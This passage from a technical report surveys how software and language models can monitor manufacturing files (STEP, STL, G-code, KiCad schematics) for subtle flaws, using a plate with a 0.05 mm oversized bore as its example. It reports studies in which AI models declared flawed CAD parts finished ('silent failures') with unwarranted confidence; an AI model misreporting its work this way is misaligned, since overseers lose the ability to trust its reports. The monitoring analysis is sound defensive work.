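The researchers fine-tuned two small open models, the 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, on 14,396 files with fewer than 500 entities each. OpenCASCADE could turn 76% of the Llama model's output into a usable solid when the model was trained on files in their original order, and 95% when it was trained on the reordered files. With the reordered files, the median error in shape also fell from 0.95 to 0.53 on the researchers' scale. The study didn't measure the effect of the notes separately.

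Each prompt included the complete STEP file of a part with a similar caption, and these examples mattered even more for producing usable files. A model trained without them produced a usable solid only 13% of the time.

This test had models generate files, so it is weak evidence of how well they can check them. A typical caption describes a flat circular lid with two mounting tabs and a recess but gives no dimensions, so the models had little need to learn exact sizes. The error score is far too coarse for a bearing seat. It averages the squared distances between points on the two surfaces and divides by the square of the part's size. The 0.05 mm flaw in the plate would add less than 0.0000001 to the score. When Shi and colleagues trained the model further with a reward for accurate shapes, any score up to 0.01 earned the full reward.

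The reordering could still help a monitor, because ordinary software can do it without changing the geometry. The preprocessing also shortens long decimal numbers to save space. A monitor's version should keep every digit, because rounding to one decimal place would turn 10.025 into 10.0 and erase the flaw.

Depth-first order also can't place all related entries next to each other. Two faces share each edge, so if the edge appears in full under one face, the other can only refer back to it. To find which faces meet at an edge, a model still has to follow reference numbers across the file. Both models were much smaller than leading ones, and a leading model of late 2026 might well follow the references in a file as short as the plate's without any reordering.

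### Sampling each face

*BrepLLM* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives the language model learned features of the solid instead of text. The software samples 32 to 64 points on each face, with more on larger faces, and records ten numbers at each point, including its coordinates and the surface's direction and mean curvature. It samples the edges in a similar way. A neural network turns each face, its edges and its place in the solid into a list of 128 numbers. A second network condenses all the faces' lists into 32 tokens, the units in which a language model takes its input, and passes them to the open model Qwen3-8B.

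The team built a dataset of 134,722 solids for training and testing, each with one question about what the object is and another about how someone would model it. On 200 held-out parts, BrepLLM named the right kind of object 60.0% of the time. The best system using a cloud of surface points scored 56.25%, and Qwen3-VL-8B, a model of similar size given three rendered views, scored 54.5%. BrepLLM's lead over the point-cloud system is only seven or eight parts, so some of it may be luck.

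Volunteers also opened the parts in FreeCAD to check the models' descriptions. They judged 83.62% of BrepLLM's details correct, compared with 79.78% for the next best system. A monitor that got one detail in six wrong would raise many false alarms.

Sampling can miss small changes within a large face, but it doesn't lose small holes, because each hole has at least one face of its own and every face gets at least 32 points. A turbine blade, for example, may have a single freeform face on each side. If that face measures 200 × 80 mm and the 64 points form an 8 × 8 grid, the points are 25 mm apart in one direction and 10 mm in the other, so a dent 5 mm across could fall between them. Software would have to compare the surface with the intended one at much closer intervals to find the dent.

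The plate has a different problem. The mean curvature of a cylinder is 1/(2r), which is 0.0500 per millimetre for a 20 mm bore and 0.0499 for the flawed one. Every sample on the bore wall therefore reflects the flaw as a 0.25% change. The samples then go through two rounds of compression by networks whose training questions never depended on such a difference. Deng and colleagues did not test whether the difference remains after compression, but there is little reason to expect that it does.

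A claim that a model takes STEP files as input can also mean much less than this. *MIRAGE-CAD* generates CAD programs from several kinds of input and has an encoder with room for 64 faces and 128 edges. *MIRAGE-CAD* (2026) acknowledges in an appendix that the software that fills these slots left them all empty in the experiments. The model received 50 statistics about the whole part, so its results don't show whether detailed face data would help.

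Specialised networks have read STEP text directly for several years. Miles, Giani and Vogt, in *Approaching STEP file analysis as a language processing task*, trained one to recognise 24 classes of machining feature, such as holes and slots. In related work, Miles and colleagues classified such features with almost 100% accuracy. The method in the first paper is deliberately insensitive to scale, which helps it identify a hole but prevents it from judging whether the hole is too wide.

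### Measuring with a geometry kernel

A monitor can also load the file into a geometry kernel and ask for measurements. With CadQuery, a short script is enough:

```python
import cadquery as cq
from OCP.BRepAdaptor import BRepAdaptor_Surface

part = cq.importers.importStep("plate.step")
for face in part.faces("%CYLINDER").vals():
    print(2 * BRepAdaptor_Surface(face.wrapped).Cylinder().Radius())
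print(round(part.val().Volume(), 2))
print(part.shells().size())
```

For the flawed plate, this prints the bore diameter (20.05), the volume in cubic millimetres (92842.68) and the number of shells (1). A sealed void would raise the number of shells to 2.

More complicated parts need a better script, because the faces in a kernel don't always match what an engineer would call a feature. A CAD operation can split the wall of one hole into two half-cylinders, which a simple count would treat as two holes. Two separate bearing seats can also share an axis and a radius. Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026), in *Done Is Not Correct*, handle both cases by grouping faces that lie on the same infinite cylinder and comparing where they start and end along its axis. Faces that overlap count as one feature, and faces with a gap between them count as two.

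Their study is the best available evidence on what language models do with such measurements. Four models designed parts from 13 written specifications, such as a flange with a ring of bolt holes, three times each. In the first condition, the model wrote its code in one attempt. In the second, it could revise the code after seeing kernel measurements of the part's overall size, volume and centre of mass, and of every cylinder's radius, axis and extent. These came without target values or a verdict, so the model itself had to compare them with the specification. In the third, the same model acted as planner, coder and checker, and the checker judged the part from the measurements.

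For each combination, the table gives the percentage of parts that met every requirement, followed by the percentage of "silent failures". A silent failure is a valid solid that the model declared finished although it broke a requirement.

| Model | One attempt | With measurements | With a checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46 / 21 | 62 / 3 | 41 / 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90 / 10 | 100 / 0 | 95 / 3 |
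| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36 / 18 | 54 / 5 | 38 / 0 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 85 / 8 | 95 / 5 | 72 / 8 |

Across the four models, silent failures fell from 22 of 156 attempts to 5 with measurements and to 4 with a checker. The checker's result is encouraging because its role is close to a monitor's, but the checker was the same model as the designer and the errors were ordinary. The designer's own confidence poorly predicted whether a part was correct. DeepSeek-V3.2's confidence averaged 0.99 on its single attempts, but only 36% of those parts were correct.

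In the second condition, an agent that changed its code had to see new measurements before the software would accept its claim to be finished. When Rodrigues and colleagues removed this rule but kept the measurements, silent failures rose from 5 to 14. The equivalent rule for a monitor is to approve a file only after measuring that exact version, since earlier measurements may no longer apply.

A kernel also measures only what someone thought to check. Partway through the study, the researchers found that some of their checks were too lenient. After they tightened them, 18 of 519 verdicts changed from pass to fail and none changed from fail to pass. Those 18 included 17 of the 48 silent failures in that set of results, so the original checks had missed about a third of the silent failures.

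Ambiguity in the written requirements also caused problems. A mechanical engineer graded 81 of the parts without seeing the software's verdicts and disagreed with it on 14. Ten of those 14 were about one L-shaped bracket, whose specification could mean a depth of either 40 or 48 mm. A monitor would have to ask which depth was intended, because measuring the part can't show that.

Most of the errors in this study were also much larger than the one in the plate. When the researchers made every permitted range four times as wide, no verdicts changed in the conditions with measurements, so the bad parts were well outside their limits. A kernel compares 20.05 with 20.021 as easily as 25 with 20, so a flaw chosen to fall just beyond a limit is no harder for it to detect. But a language model that makes the comparison itself may treat 20.05 as close enough.

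*CADSmith* (Barkley, Loghmani and Barati Farimani, 2026) shows how the choice of measurements can limit a checker. The system gave a Claude Opus model the request, the CadQuery code, three rendered views and a set of kernel measurements to judge whether each part was right. On 100 prompts, the full system reached a median IoU of 0.963, compared with 0.809 for a single unaided attempt. Some of that gain came from looking up documentation and repairing code over several rounds. But the measurements describe only the solid as a whole: its volume, overall size, centre of mass, validity, and numbers of faces, edges and corners. The correct and flawed plates match on all of these except volume, which differs by 16 mm³. A checker with this list would have to rely on the code to notice the wide bore.

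Barkley and colleagues included the renders because a badly deformed part can still have the right overall size and volume, and a picture is a quick way to notice the deformation.

Other flaws need other measurements. Singh and colleagues compute the thinnest wall anywhere in a part and flag anything under 1 mm. They also flag holes that are hard to drill because they are narrower than 2 mm or more than eight times as deep as they are wide. When the software can't determine the wall thickness, they record that as a separate outcome. A monitor should do the same, so that a failed measurement isn't mistaken for a part with no thin walls. Some conversions also turn a cylinder into a freeform surface, which has no radius to report. If the requirements call for a bearing seat and the kernel lists no cylinder there, the monitor should treat the seat as missing until it has measured the surface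 another way.

Engineers can give the model a fixed list of measurements or let it run its own queries. *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation* (2026) takes the first approach, using OpenCASCADE code to convert a STEP file into a list of cylinders, with their radii and centres, for the model's prompt. *AgentsCAD* (2026), a system that looks for features that are hard to 3D print, describes each face by its type, area, direction, centre and neighbours. A fixed list is short and repeatable. Queries let the model follow up on something odd, but it may never ask about a feature such as a bore. It is probably safest to run a standard set of measurements on every part and then allow further queries.

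### What the geometry leaves out

CadQuery's STEP export of the flawed plate does not contain "20 H7" in any form, so the kernel can compute the bore's diameter but not whether it is acceptable.

AP242, the version of STEP that industry now favours for complete product models, can attach tolerances, surface finish and material to the geometry. It has an entity called `LIMITS_AND_FITS` for codes such as H7. Many programs still write the older AP203 and AP214 versions, and those files often contain little besides geometry, names and colours. The header shows which version a file uses, but even an AP242 file can lack tolerances, so the monitor should search for the tolerance entities and check which faces they refer to. If it finds none, it needs the drawing.

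Using the wrong material doesn't change a part's geometry. At 92.8 cm³, the plate weighs about 251 g in a common aluminium alloy and 729 g in steel, so the buyer could tell the finished parts apart with a kitchen scale. Weighing can't reveal a missing heat treatment, because heat treatment barely changes an alloy's density, even though it can make the metal several times stronger. To check for it, the buyer needs a hardness test or the supplier's certificate. The monitor's job is to compare the material in the purchase order with the one in the specification.

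Surface finish is similar. A bore can have the right diameter in the file but come out too rough for a bearing if the instruction to grind it has disappeared. The monitor can look for that instruction in the drawing, and an inspector can measure the finished bore's roughness.

### The plate as triangles

An STL file contains even less. It is a list of triangles, in either text or binary form. The following triangle is part of the bore's wall, from a mesh that divides the circle into 32 segments:

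```
facet normal -0.995185 -0.098017 0
  outer loop
    vertex 10.025000 0.000000 -5.000000
    vertex 10.025000 0.000000 5.000000
    vertex 9.832372 1.955780 -5.000000
  endloop
endfacet
```

The normal points towards the axis, away from the metal. The whole plate takes 144 triangles, or about 1,000 lines of text. It has only 72 distinct corner points, but the file repeats each one in every triangle that uses it, six times on average.

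The format has no field for units, so the 10.025 could be in millimetres or inches. The only way to tell is to compare the overall size with the requirements. The newer 3MF format records the unit.

The format doesn't store features either. In this example the radius happens to be visible because the bore is centred on the origin and one corner lies on the x-axis. If the bore were centred 37 mm along that axis, the same corner would have an x-coordinate of 47.025. To measure the bore, software first has to recognise that 64 of the triangles form a cylinder. Autodesk's *Autonomous Geometry Processing Using Machine Learning and Forge* describes an application from the company CCTech that sorts the triangles into six types of surface, such as planes, cylinders and cones, and then groups the surfaces into holes, chamfers and fillets.

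The monitor's software can avoid the guesswork if it makes the mesh from a STEP file itself. The method in *STEP-Parts* (2026) records which face of the original solid each triangle came from, so all 64 triangles keep the label of the bore's cylinder. An STL file has no standard place for such labels, so they must be stored in a separate file.

Flat triangles also shrink a round hole, as OpenSCAD's polygons do. Exporters normally place the corners on the true circle, so the middle of each flat strip lies a little inside it. If the circle has radius r and n segments, each segment spans an angle of 2π/n, and the middle of the strip is r cos(π/n) from the axis. The error there is

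e = r(1 − cos(π/n))

With a radius of 10 mm and 32 segments, e is 0.048 mm. The flaw in the plate changes the radius by only 0.025 mm, about half as much. Software that measures the flawed bore between opposite flat strips gets 19.95 mm, so the bore appears too small for the bearing when it is actually too large.

A circle fitted through the corners still gives the correct diameter, 20.05 mm, provided that the exporter put them on the true circle and wrote enough decimal places. A finer mesh also reduces the error, which is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the number of segments. With 69 segments, the error in the diameter falls to the width of the permitted range, 0.021 mm, and with 217 it falls to a tenth of that, but the 217-segment mesh has 884 triangles and more than 6,000 lines. If a STEP file exists, measuring the bore there is simpler and more reliable.

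### Volume and separate shells

A mesh gives up its volume much more readily than its features. Take one triangle with corners a, b and c, written as vectors from the origin. Together with the origin, the triangle forms a tetrahedron, and its volume is a·(b × c)/6. The result is positive if the triangle faces away from the origin and negative if it faces towards it. When software adds up the results for the whole mesh,

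V = (1/6) Σ a·(b × c)

the parts of the tetrahedra that lie outside the solid cancel out, and the total is the volume of the solid.

The formula works only if the surface is closed and all the triangles face the right way. A simple test is to move the origin and repeat the calculation. If the total changes, the mesh has a gap or a flipped triangle.

The triangles around a sealed void face into it, away from the metal, so the 10 × 10 × 5 mm void in the earlier example contributes −500 mm³ to the total.

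The monitor can't compare this total with the volume of the exact solid without a correction, because the flat strips make the bore slightly smaller and leave more metal in the plate. With 32 segments, the mesh of the flawed plate has a volume of 92,863 mm³, while the exact volume of the correct plate is 92,858 mm³, so the plate with the oversized hole appears to contain too much material. A mesh of the correct plate with the same 32 segments has a volume of 92,879 mm³, and comparing the two meshes correctly shows the flawed plate to be 16 mm³ short. The difference between an exact solid and its mesh is too small to hide a void of 500 mm³, but it can hide a small change in a bore.

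Counting shells is the more direct way to look for voids, and it needs no expected volume. Software groups triangles that connect through shared edges, and each group is a shell. The correct plate has one shell, which includes the wall of the bore because that wall joins the top and bottom faces. A sealed void adds a second shell, because its triangles share no edges with the outer surface.

A second group can also be a loose body, such as a washer the designer left in the same file. The software can usually distinguish the two by each group's signed volume, which is negative for a void and positive for a separate body. Flipped triangles can reverse the sign, so the software should also test whether one shell lies inside the other. Roscoe and colleagues cite AVOID, a program that the team behind SAMS developed earlier specifically for this class of flaw.

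### Language models and meshes

The volume and shell checks need no language model, and there is little evidence that one could do the same work from the triangle list. Garcia, López de Calle and Sarasua (2025), in *Do LLMs understand shapes?*, tried to have a language model recognise CAD features in STL files. *Large Language Models for Computer-Aided Design* (Zhang, Le and colleagues, 2025) reports that Garcia and colleagues gave Qwen-2 the text version of the files, and that the attempt failed because of repeated interruptions and a lack of memory. This suggests the format was too demanding for that model on the available hardware, but it doesn't show whether a language model can understand shapes.

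A current model could easily read the thousand lines of the plate's mesh, but a detailed mesh of a scanned object can have a million triangles, or seven million lines. The newer projects therefore convert the mesh into something shorter.

*USDCraft* (2026), a system that rebuilds objects with moving parts for simulations, cuts the mesh into horizontal layers. It writes each layer as a grid that marks which cells contain part of the surface, and adds the measured positions of openings, protrusions and interior fittings. The language model can also trigger a closer inspection of a region. Cells without any surface count as "unknown", because a closed outer skin doesn't prove that the inside is solid.

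These maps could help a monitor find hidden voids, since a layer that passes through a void contains a second outline inside the first. They would not help with the bore, because separating the two diameters by position alone would require cells about 0.025 mm wide, or 4,800 along the length of the plate.

*SIMART* (2026) divides a single mesh into movable parts, such as the doors and drawers of a cabinet. It also begins with a grid, but a three-dimensional one, which a neural network compresses into a small set of learned tokens. A Qwen3-VL model receives these tokens with a picture and a text instruction. As with BrepLLM, the network learns from its training task which details to keep, and finding the edge of a door doesn't require a precise hole diameter.

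The assistant in *Task-Driven 3D Printability Assistance via Geometry- and Knowledge-Grounded LLM Reasoning* (2026) comes closest of these systems to a manufacturing check. It takes an STL file from the user and advises on how to print the part for a particular purpose. According to the paper, earlier language-model systems for manufacturing answered questions, watched prints in progress or diagnosed defects, but did not start from the user's mesh. The user has to supply the part's purpose, because such advice depends on it and an STL file does not record it.

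## G-code for printers and machine tools

Unlike STEP files and meshes, which describe a shape, G-code describes the movements a machine makes to produce one. It is the last file before the machine starts, so a monitor that reads it can catch changes someone made after finishing the CAD model. But the monitor has to work out the shape from the movements, and some of the values that control those movements are stored only in the machine's memory.

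### A few lines for a printer

These lines print two sides of a square:

```
M82                      ; E is a running total
G92 E0                   ; start counting filament at zero
G0 X20 Y20 Z0.2 F7800
G1 X60 Y20 E1.33 F1200
G1 Y60 E2.66
```

Each line consists of words, each a letter followed by a number. `G0` moves the nozzle without printing, and `G1` moves it in a straight line, in this example while pushing out plastic. X, Y and Z give the destination in millimetres, and F gives the speed in millimetres per minute. E gives the position of the filament, the plastic wire that feeds the nozzle. The fourth line therefore moves the nozzle 40 mm to the right and feeds 1.33 mm of filament.

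The last line has no X, Z or F. *Formalizing Linear Motion G-Code for Invariant Checking and Differential Testing* (He, Nandi and Pai, 2025) explains that an omitted value keeps its last setting, so the nozzle stays at X60 and continues at the same speed. The line feeds another 1.33 mm of filament, because `M82` makes E a running total. After `M83`, E would be the amount for each move, and the same line would feed 2.66 mm.

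According to Galil's documentation for its motion controllers, a `G90` command, which makes positions absolute, also overrides an earlier `M83`. Other controllers leave the extruder's mode unchanged after a `G90`. To tell how much plastic one line feeds, a monitor has to track these commands from the start of the file and apply the right controller's rules.

### A few lines for a mill

This program finishes the plate's bore after a drill has opened a rough hole. X0 Y0 is the centre of the bore, and Z0 is the top of the plate.

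```
G21 G90 G17 G40 G54      ; mm, absolute, XY plane, no compensation
T1 M6                    ; load tool 1
G43 H1                   ; apply its length
S3000 M3                 ; start the spindle
G0 X0 Y0
G0 Z2
G1 Z-10.5 F300
G1 X5 F200
G3 I-5
G1 X0
G0 Z2
M2
```

The cutter goes down through the middle of the hole, moves 5 mm to the right and cuts a full circle anticlockwise (`G3`). `I-5` puts the circle's centre 5 mm to the left of where the cutter starts the circle. If the previous line had stopped at X6, the circle would have the same radius but its centre would be 1 mm too far to the right. A reader who looks only at the `G3` line can find the radius of the path but not its position.

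The first line sets several modes that stay in force until another command changes them. LinuxCNC, an open-source program that controls machine tools, sorts such commands into groups, and one command from each group applies at a time. For example, `G20` selects inches and `G21` selects millimetres. Modes can carry over from the previous program or from a command the operator typed. If a file contains neither `G20` nor `G21`, `X5` could mean 5 mm on one machine and 5 inches on another. LinuxCNC's manual recommends an opening line that sets every mode the program relies on, and a short script can check that the line is there.

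Some values stay in the machine after a program ends. For example, `G54` selects a coordinate system whose origin the machine stores even when the power is off, so a hole's position on the metal depends on a number that isn't in the file. LinuxCNC programs can contain variables and conditions, and can read the machine's configuration. An operator can also switch on a mode that skips every line beginning with a slash. Software that interprets such a program needs all of these settings, and a language model that reads only the text has to guess them.

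### The bore and the tool table

If the path has radius r and the cutter has diameter d, the bore's diameter is

D = 2r + d

A 10 mm cutter following a circular path of 5 mm radius makes a 20 mm bore. A path radius of 5.025 mm makes the flawed 20.05 mm bore, but so does a 5 mm radius with a cutter that measures 10.05 mm. The cutter appears in the program only as `T1`, and even a comment such as "10 mm end mill" wouldn't show the actual diameter of the cutter in the machine.

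Machinists often use cutter compensation to deal with this. The program traces the wall of the bore itself, with a radius R of 10 mm. The command `G41` or `G42` tells the controller to shift the cutter sideways by half its diameter, which the controller looks up in a tool table. If the table lists the diameter as t, the bore comes out at

D = 2R + d − t

When the table is right, t equals d and the bore measures 20 mm, whichever cutter the machinist uses. The identical program cuts a 20.05 mm bore if the table still lists 9.95 mm from an older cutter and the new one measures 10 mm.

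LinuxCNC keeps its tool table as a text file in the machine's configuration folder, so a monitor could easily read a copy. It would also need to know how the shop fills in the table. The diameter column should contain the cutter's full measured diameter if the program traces the finished wall, but only the difference from the nominal size if the program already allows for a cutter of that size. Entries of 10 and 0 can therefore both be correct for the same cutter.

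A program can also rewrite the tool table, using `G10 L1` in LinuxCNC, so one job can change the result of the next. The monitor should flag every command that changes stored values and request a copy of the tool table and coordinate offsets taken just before the run. Someone still has to compare the table with the real cutter, or measure the finished bore with a gauge.

*Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation* adds that a sound toolpath can still cause a collision if someone has moved a clamp or loaded a larger block of metal. It argues for using fixed rules to check the code independently after a language model has written it.

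### Reading the machine's display

Showing a model the control screen can give it the missing state. In *Few-Shot VLM-Based G-Code and HMI Verification in CNC Machining*, Hashem Pour, Mahjourian and Nguyen (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 short lathe programs with matching screenshots. Three lights on the screen show whether the collet, which grips the workpiece, is closed and whether the machine has located the zero points of its X and Z axes. The prompt stated that a spindle command requires a closed collet and that movement along an axis requires that axis's light to be on.

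The test had 16 pairs, two for each of eight scenarios. The researchers ran it with and without seven worked examples, and with and without an enlarged crop of the lights. The table restates their scores as correct answers out of 16.

| Task | No examples | No examples, crop | Examples | Examples and crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collet light | 11 | 11 | 5 | 8 |
| X light | 10 | 12 | 12 | 15 |
| Z light | 11 | 12 | 13 | 12 |
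| Is the G-code valid? | 14 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Do the code and screen agree? | 11 | 10 | 12 | 12 |

Hashem Pour and colleagues conclude that examples improved the checks overall. But with the examples alone, GPT-4.1 got only five answers right on the collet light, where random guessing would average eight. The researchers suggest that the light's different size and appearance may be the reason. A wrong answer about this light is dangerous because a loose workpiece can fly out of a spinning lathe.

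The model is old and there were only 16 cases, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. The choice of input is a more lasting problem, because a controller already stores the state behind each light as data. LinuxCNC, for example, lets a program read the current units, the tool number, the tool's diameter and the machine's input signals. A monitor should get this data as text when the controller can supply it, and use a screenshot only when the controller can't.

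The faults in the G-code were also easy to catch, such as an unknown command or a speed with no number after it. A controller's own interpreter rejects most of these before the machine moves.

### Six models in 2023

*Towards Foundational AI Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2023) reports the first broad test of language models on G-code. Jignasu, Marshall and colleagues changed one `G1` in a 204-line printer file to `G13`, an invalid command, and asked six models to find the error. GPT-4 found it at once, and Claude 2 found it after a hint that the command was invalid. GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard each picked a correct line, and Bard gave its answer with great confidence. StarCoder did not understand the task, and the file was too long for Llama 2.

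The models also had to recognise a cube, a cylinder and an S-shape from their G-code. Bard mistook the cube for a Benchy, a small boat that people print to test their printers. The models generally did better with one layer than with a whole file, which the researchers had to split into chunks of 500 lines for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 350 for Bard. The prompt's glossary also wrongly described `M109` as setting the temperature of the print bed, when the command sets the nozzle's temperature and waits for the nozzle to reach it. A monitor that relied on that glossary could flag a good file or pass a bad one.

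Current models can take in far more text, but printer files are still awkwardly long. Suppose a printer makes the plate solid, with lines 0.4 mm wide and layers 0.2 mm high. Each of the 50 layers needs about 200 parallel passes to cover the plate's 80 mm width, and each pass takes two commands. The file has roughly 20,000 lines, or perhaps 400,000 tokens, nearly all of them coordinates.

### How LLM-ADAM screens a print

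*LLM-ADAM* (May 2026) avoids giving the whole file to a model and divides the work into four steps.

A language model first extracts the print settings into a fixed schema, a form with a named field for each setting. The fields cover temperatures, layer heights, line widths, filament feed, fan speeds and the settings that hold the part to the bed. The model leaves a field empty if the file lacks the value and can add notes about unusual commands. Ordinary code then converts the units.

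In the second step, a model reads the manuals for the printer and the material, and fills in a matching form with the recommended range for each setting. The researchers had found that the ranges models gave from memory could differ from those in the manuals.

Ordinary code does the third step, which is to compare the two forms. For a setting with value v and a recommended range from l to u, the deviation Δ is

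Δ = l − v if v is below the range
Δ = 0 if v is within the range
Δ = v − u if v is above the range

The code also divides Δ by the width of the range, u − l, so that the judge can compare settings with different units. For example, if the manual's recommended nozzle temperature is 200 to 220 °C and the file sets 235 °C, the deviation is 15 °C, or 0.75 of the range.

In the last step, another model receives both forms, the table of deviations and a shortened copy of the G-code. It chooses one of five labels: sound, too little plastic, too much plastic, warping, or stringing (fine threads of plastic between parts of the print). This step needs judgment because settings interact, and a value outside its range doesn't always spoil a print.

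The researchers tested the system on 200 parts they had printed and inspected by eye. The parts covered every combination of two printers, two materials and the five labels, with ten sets of settings for each combination. Some parts without defects had settings outside the recommended ranges, so a system that flagged every deviation would do badly.

The models extracted settings fairly accurately. On 20 files with 18 settings each, GPT-5.4-mini got 94.4% of the values right, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 93.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash got 91.1%. Even the best model got an average of one value per file wrong, and that error carries into the later steps.

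A screening test on 40 files compared the full system with a single prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct labels. The last column gives each model's average score as the judge, and in all of those runs GPT-5.4-mini did the extraction.

| Model | Simple prompt | Improved prompt | Judge in LLM-ADAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20.0 | 27.5 | 72.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.0 | 47.5 | 82.5 |
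| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.5 | 57.5 | 85.8 |

GPT-5.4-mini with the simple prompt did no better than chance, which is 20% with five equally common labels. The best version of LLM-ADAM, which used Gemini for both the manuals and the judgment, labelled 87.5% of all 200 files correctly. The best single prompt, also with Gemini, scored 59.5%.

The researchers attribute the 28-point gain to the division of labour. That probably explains part of it, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect, because the single prompt included only the shortened G-code, not the manuals. A fairer test would have included the same recommended ranges in the single prompt.

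Most of the remaining mistakes were false alarms. The 40 screening files included eight sound ones, and the best of the six leading versions passed four of them. One version passed none. In a workshop where five files in 100 are bad, a monitor that catches all five but also flags half of the sound files would raise about 52 alarms, only five of them real. The false-alarm rate might be lower on everyday files, because the researchers chose some of the sound ones to be difficult.

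All the defects came from process settings, such as temperature or the amount of filament, so the study doesn't test whether the system would detect a changed shape, such as a missing hole. *LLM-ADAM* suggests that screening could also catch deliberate edits, but its files contained none.

### Four layers out of fifty

The software that shortens each file keeps the block of settings, the start-up commands, the first three layers and the last layer. This suits the defects in the study. If the nozzle is too hot for the whole print, both the settings and the first layer show it. Bed adhesion problems also tend to start in the first layers.

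For the printed plate, the judge would receive four of the 50 layers. The bore runs through all of them, so it would appear in the text. The sealed void of 10 × 10 × 5 mm from the earlier example would not, because it occupies 25 layers in the middle. A temperature change halfway up, or a few middle layers with too little plastic, would also be missing. On a part 100 mm tall, the judge would receive four of 500 layers. Even a better model could not detect changes confined to the middle layers unless something summarized them for it.

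Slicers usually write the block of settings as comments, which don't control the machine. The block may list an intended line width of 0.4 mm, but the E values control how much plastic comes out. Software should calculate the width from the movements and report any mismatch with the block.

### Summaries of the whole file

Ordinary software can read all 20,000 lines in a moment and pass the model a short table. The simplest table has one row for each layer, 50 in all for the plate, and lists the layer's height, outer dimensions, printing speed and amount of filament.

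Each solid layer of the plate contains about 1,857 mm³ of plastic. Filament is commonly 1.75 mm in diameter, with a cross-section of 2.405 mm², so a layer uses 772 mm of it. The void would remove 20 mm³ from a layer, or 8.3 mm of filament. That is only about 1%, but the drop would appear in 25 consecutive rows and then end. Most printed parts aren't solid, and the walls around a void in such a part can use more plastic than the void saves. The amount of filament would still change at the same heights, so the monitor should look for increases as well as decreases.

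The amount of plastic per millimetre of movement is a more direct check on extrusion. If a move has length L and feeds a length ΔE of filament with cross-section A, and the layer height is h, the printed line has a width of about

w = A ΔE / (L h)

The first printed side of the square has a width of 2.405 × 1.33 / (40 × 0.2), or 0.40 mm, which is reasonable for a 0.4 mm nozzle. Software can calculate the width for every printing move and list the smallest, typical and largest in each layer. It has to follow the commands that change the meaning of E, or the results will be wrong.

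There is some evidence that whole-file summaries can detect deliberate changes. In the blind test by Beckwith and colleagues, simple statistics on the complete files found 50 of the 60 altered files. These statistics included the number of layers, the range of positions, the length of filament and the counts of common commands. Most of the altered files were changed only in the middle half, and the statistics found all of those. The two machine-learning methods, which used clustering, found 28 and 35 of the 60. But the team could compare thousands of versions of one bracket, and a monitor usually has a single file.

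The monitor could also catch the uniform change that the team missed by comparing line widths with the nozzle size and total volume with the part's volume, rather than with other files or layers.

The monitor should also get every command that isn't a movement, such as a change to temperature or fan speed, along with the layer where it occurs. These commands usually take up a tiny part of the file, so there is little reason to shorten them. *LLM-ADAM* did not test either kind of summary, so nobody has measured how much they would improve its judge.

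### Rebuilding the shape from the path

A table of totals can miss a hole in the wrong place, because moving a hole hardly changes the amount of plastic. To catch this, software has to reconstruct the path and the shape it produces. GlitchFinder, a program by He and colleagues, turns each printing move into a box as wide as the nozzle and as tall as the layer. It then samples points from the boxes and compares them with points from a second G-code file. On one real part, it showed before printing that a slightly curved gap between thin walls would come out rectangular. A monitor could also draw the boxes one layer at a time and give the model pictures of the layers that look unusual.

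In GlitchFinder's formal rules, a move adds the same box whatever its E value, so the boxes show where the nozzle travels but not how much plastic it leaves there. A rebuilt shape can therefore look perfect even when the print would be weak, so the monitor needs the line widths too. The method also covers only straight moves and layers of equal height.

For a mill, the software subtracts the space the cutter sweeps through from the block of metal. *MillBill* (2026) does this for any milling program and measures how much of the final surface lies within 0.1 mm of the intended part. The researchers used it to score G-code that AI agents wrote themselves for 100 parts from a public CAD library. The agents had a tool library and could run their own code. The agent with GPT-6 Astra got 94.3% of the surface within tolerance on average, and the one with Claude Opus 5.5 got 83.0%. An agent with the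 smaller Qwen3.8-27B scored 7.9% on the parts that could be scored, worse than the 10.6% for the uncut blocks.

These experiments test how well models write G-code, and the two leading models had only $2 per part and no feedback on their programs. Even so, the results suggest that a monitor should check AI-written G-code for the agents' main errors, which were in tool offsets and in converting coordinates after turning the part on its side. A line with one of these errors can look normal by itself, but the simulation shows a gouge or leftover metal. *MillBill*'s own system leaves all coordinates to geometry software and scored 97.4%, or 97.0% without any language model.

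The 0.1 mm tolerance is too loose for the bearing seat. The flawed bore's wall is only 0.025 mm from its correct position, so it would pass even at 0.05 mm, the strictest setting the researchers tried. The simulator calculates the cutter's path exactly, so it could apply a tighter limit to the bore. But it would still take the cutter's diameter from a tool library, so the result would be wrong if the real cutter had a different diameter.

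*MillBill*'s simulation also leaves out clamps, collisions with the tool holder, and the bending and wear of the cutter. It doesn't simulate thread cutting either, so an inspector has to check threaded holes with a thread gauge.

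## A circuit board as a drawing, KiCad files and JSON

To check a circuit, a monitor first has to work out which pins share a net, whereas most of its checks on a machine part measure a shape. An engineer can send it the schematic as a PDF drawing, as the design program's own file, or as a list of nets. KiCad, a free program for designing circuit boards, can produce all three.

In *PCB-QA*, Srinivasan, Turnbull and colleagues (2026) asked language models 480 yes-or-no questions about eight circuit boards and varied the files they supplied with the questions. In a trial on a quarter of the questions, GPT-5.4 Nano, a small OpenAI model, answered 43% correctly from the PDF, 55% from files that KiCad exports and 88% from a simplified version in JSON, a common text format for structured data. The JSON version also contained information the other two lacked, so the format explains only part of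 the difference.

### One net in three files

KiCad saves a schematic as a list of things to draw. KiCad's *Schematic File Format* specifies a position and an angle for each symbol and the coordinates of both ends of each wire, but no list of nets. The shortened lines below draw the regulator's feedback net, which joins R1, R2 and the feedback pin (FB) of the regulator chip, U1.

```
(symbol "Device:R"
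  (pin passive line (at 0 3.81 270) (number "1"))
  (pin passive line (at 0 -3.81 90) (number "2")))
(symbol "Regulator"
  (pin input line (at 12.7 -2.54 180) (name "FB") (number "4")))

(junction (at 100.33 58.42))
(wire (pts (xy 88.9 58.42) (xy 100.33 58.42)))
(wire (pts (xy 100.33 54.61) (xy 100.33 58.42)))
(wire (pts (xy 100.33 58.42) (xy 100.33 62.23)))

(symbol (lib_id "Regulator") (at 76.2 55.88 0)
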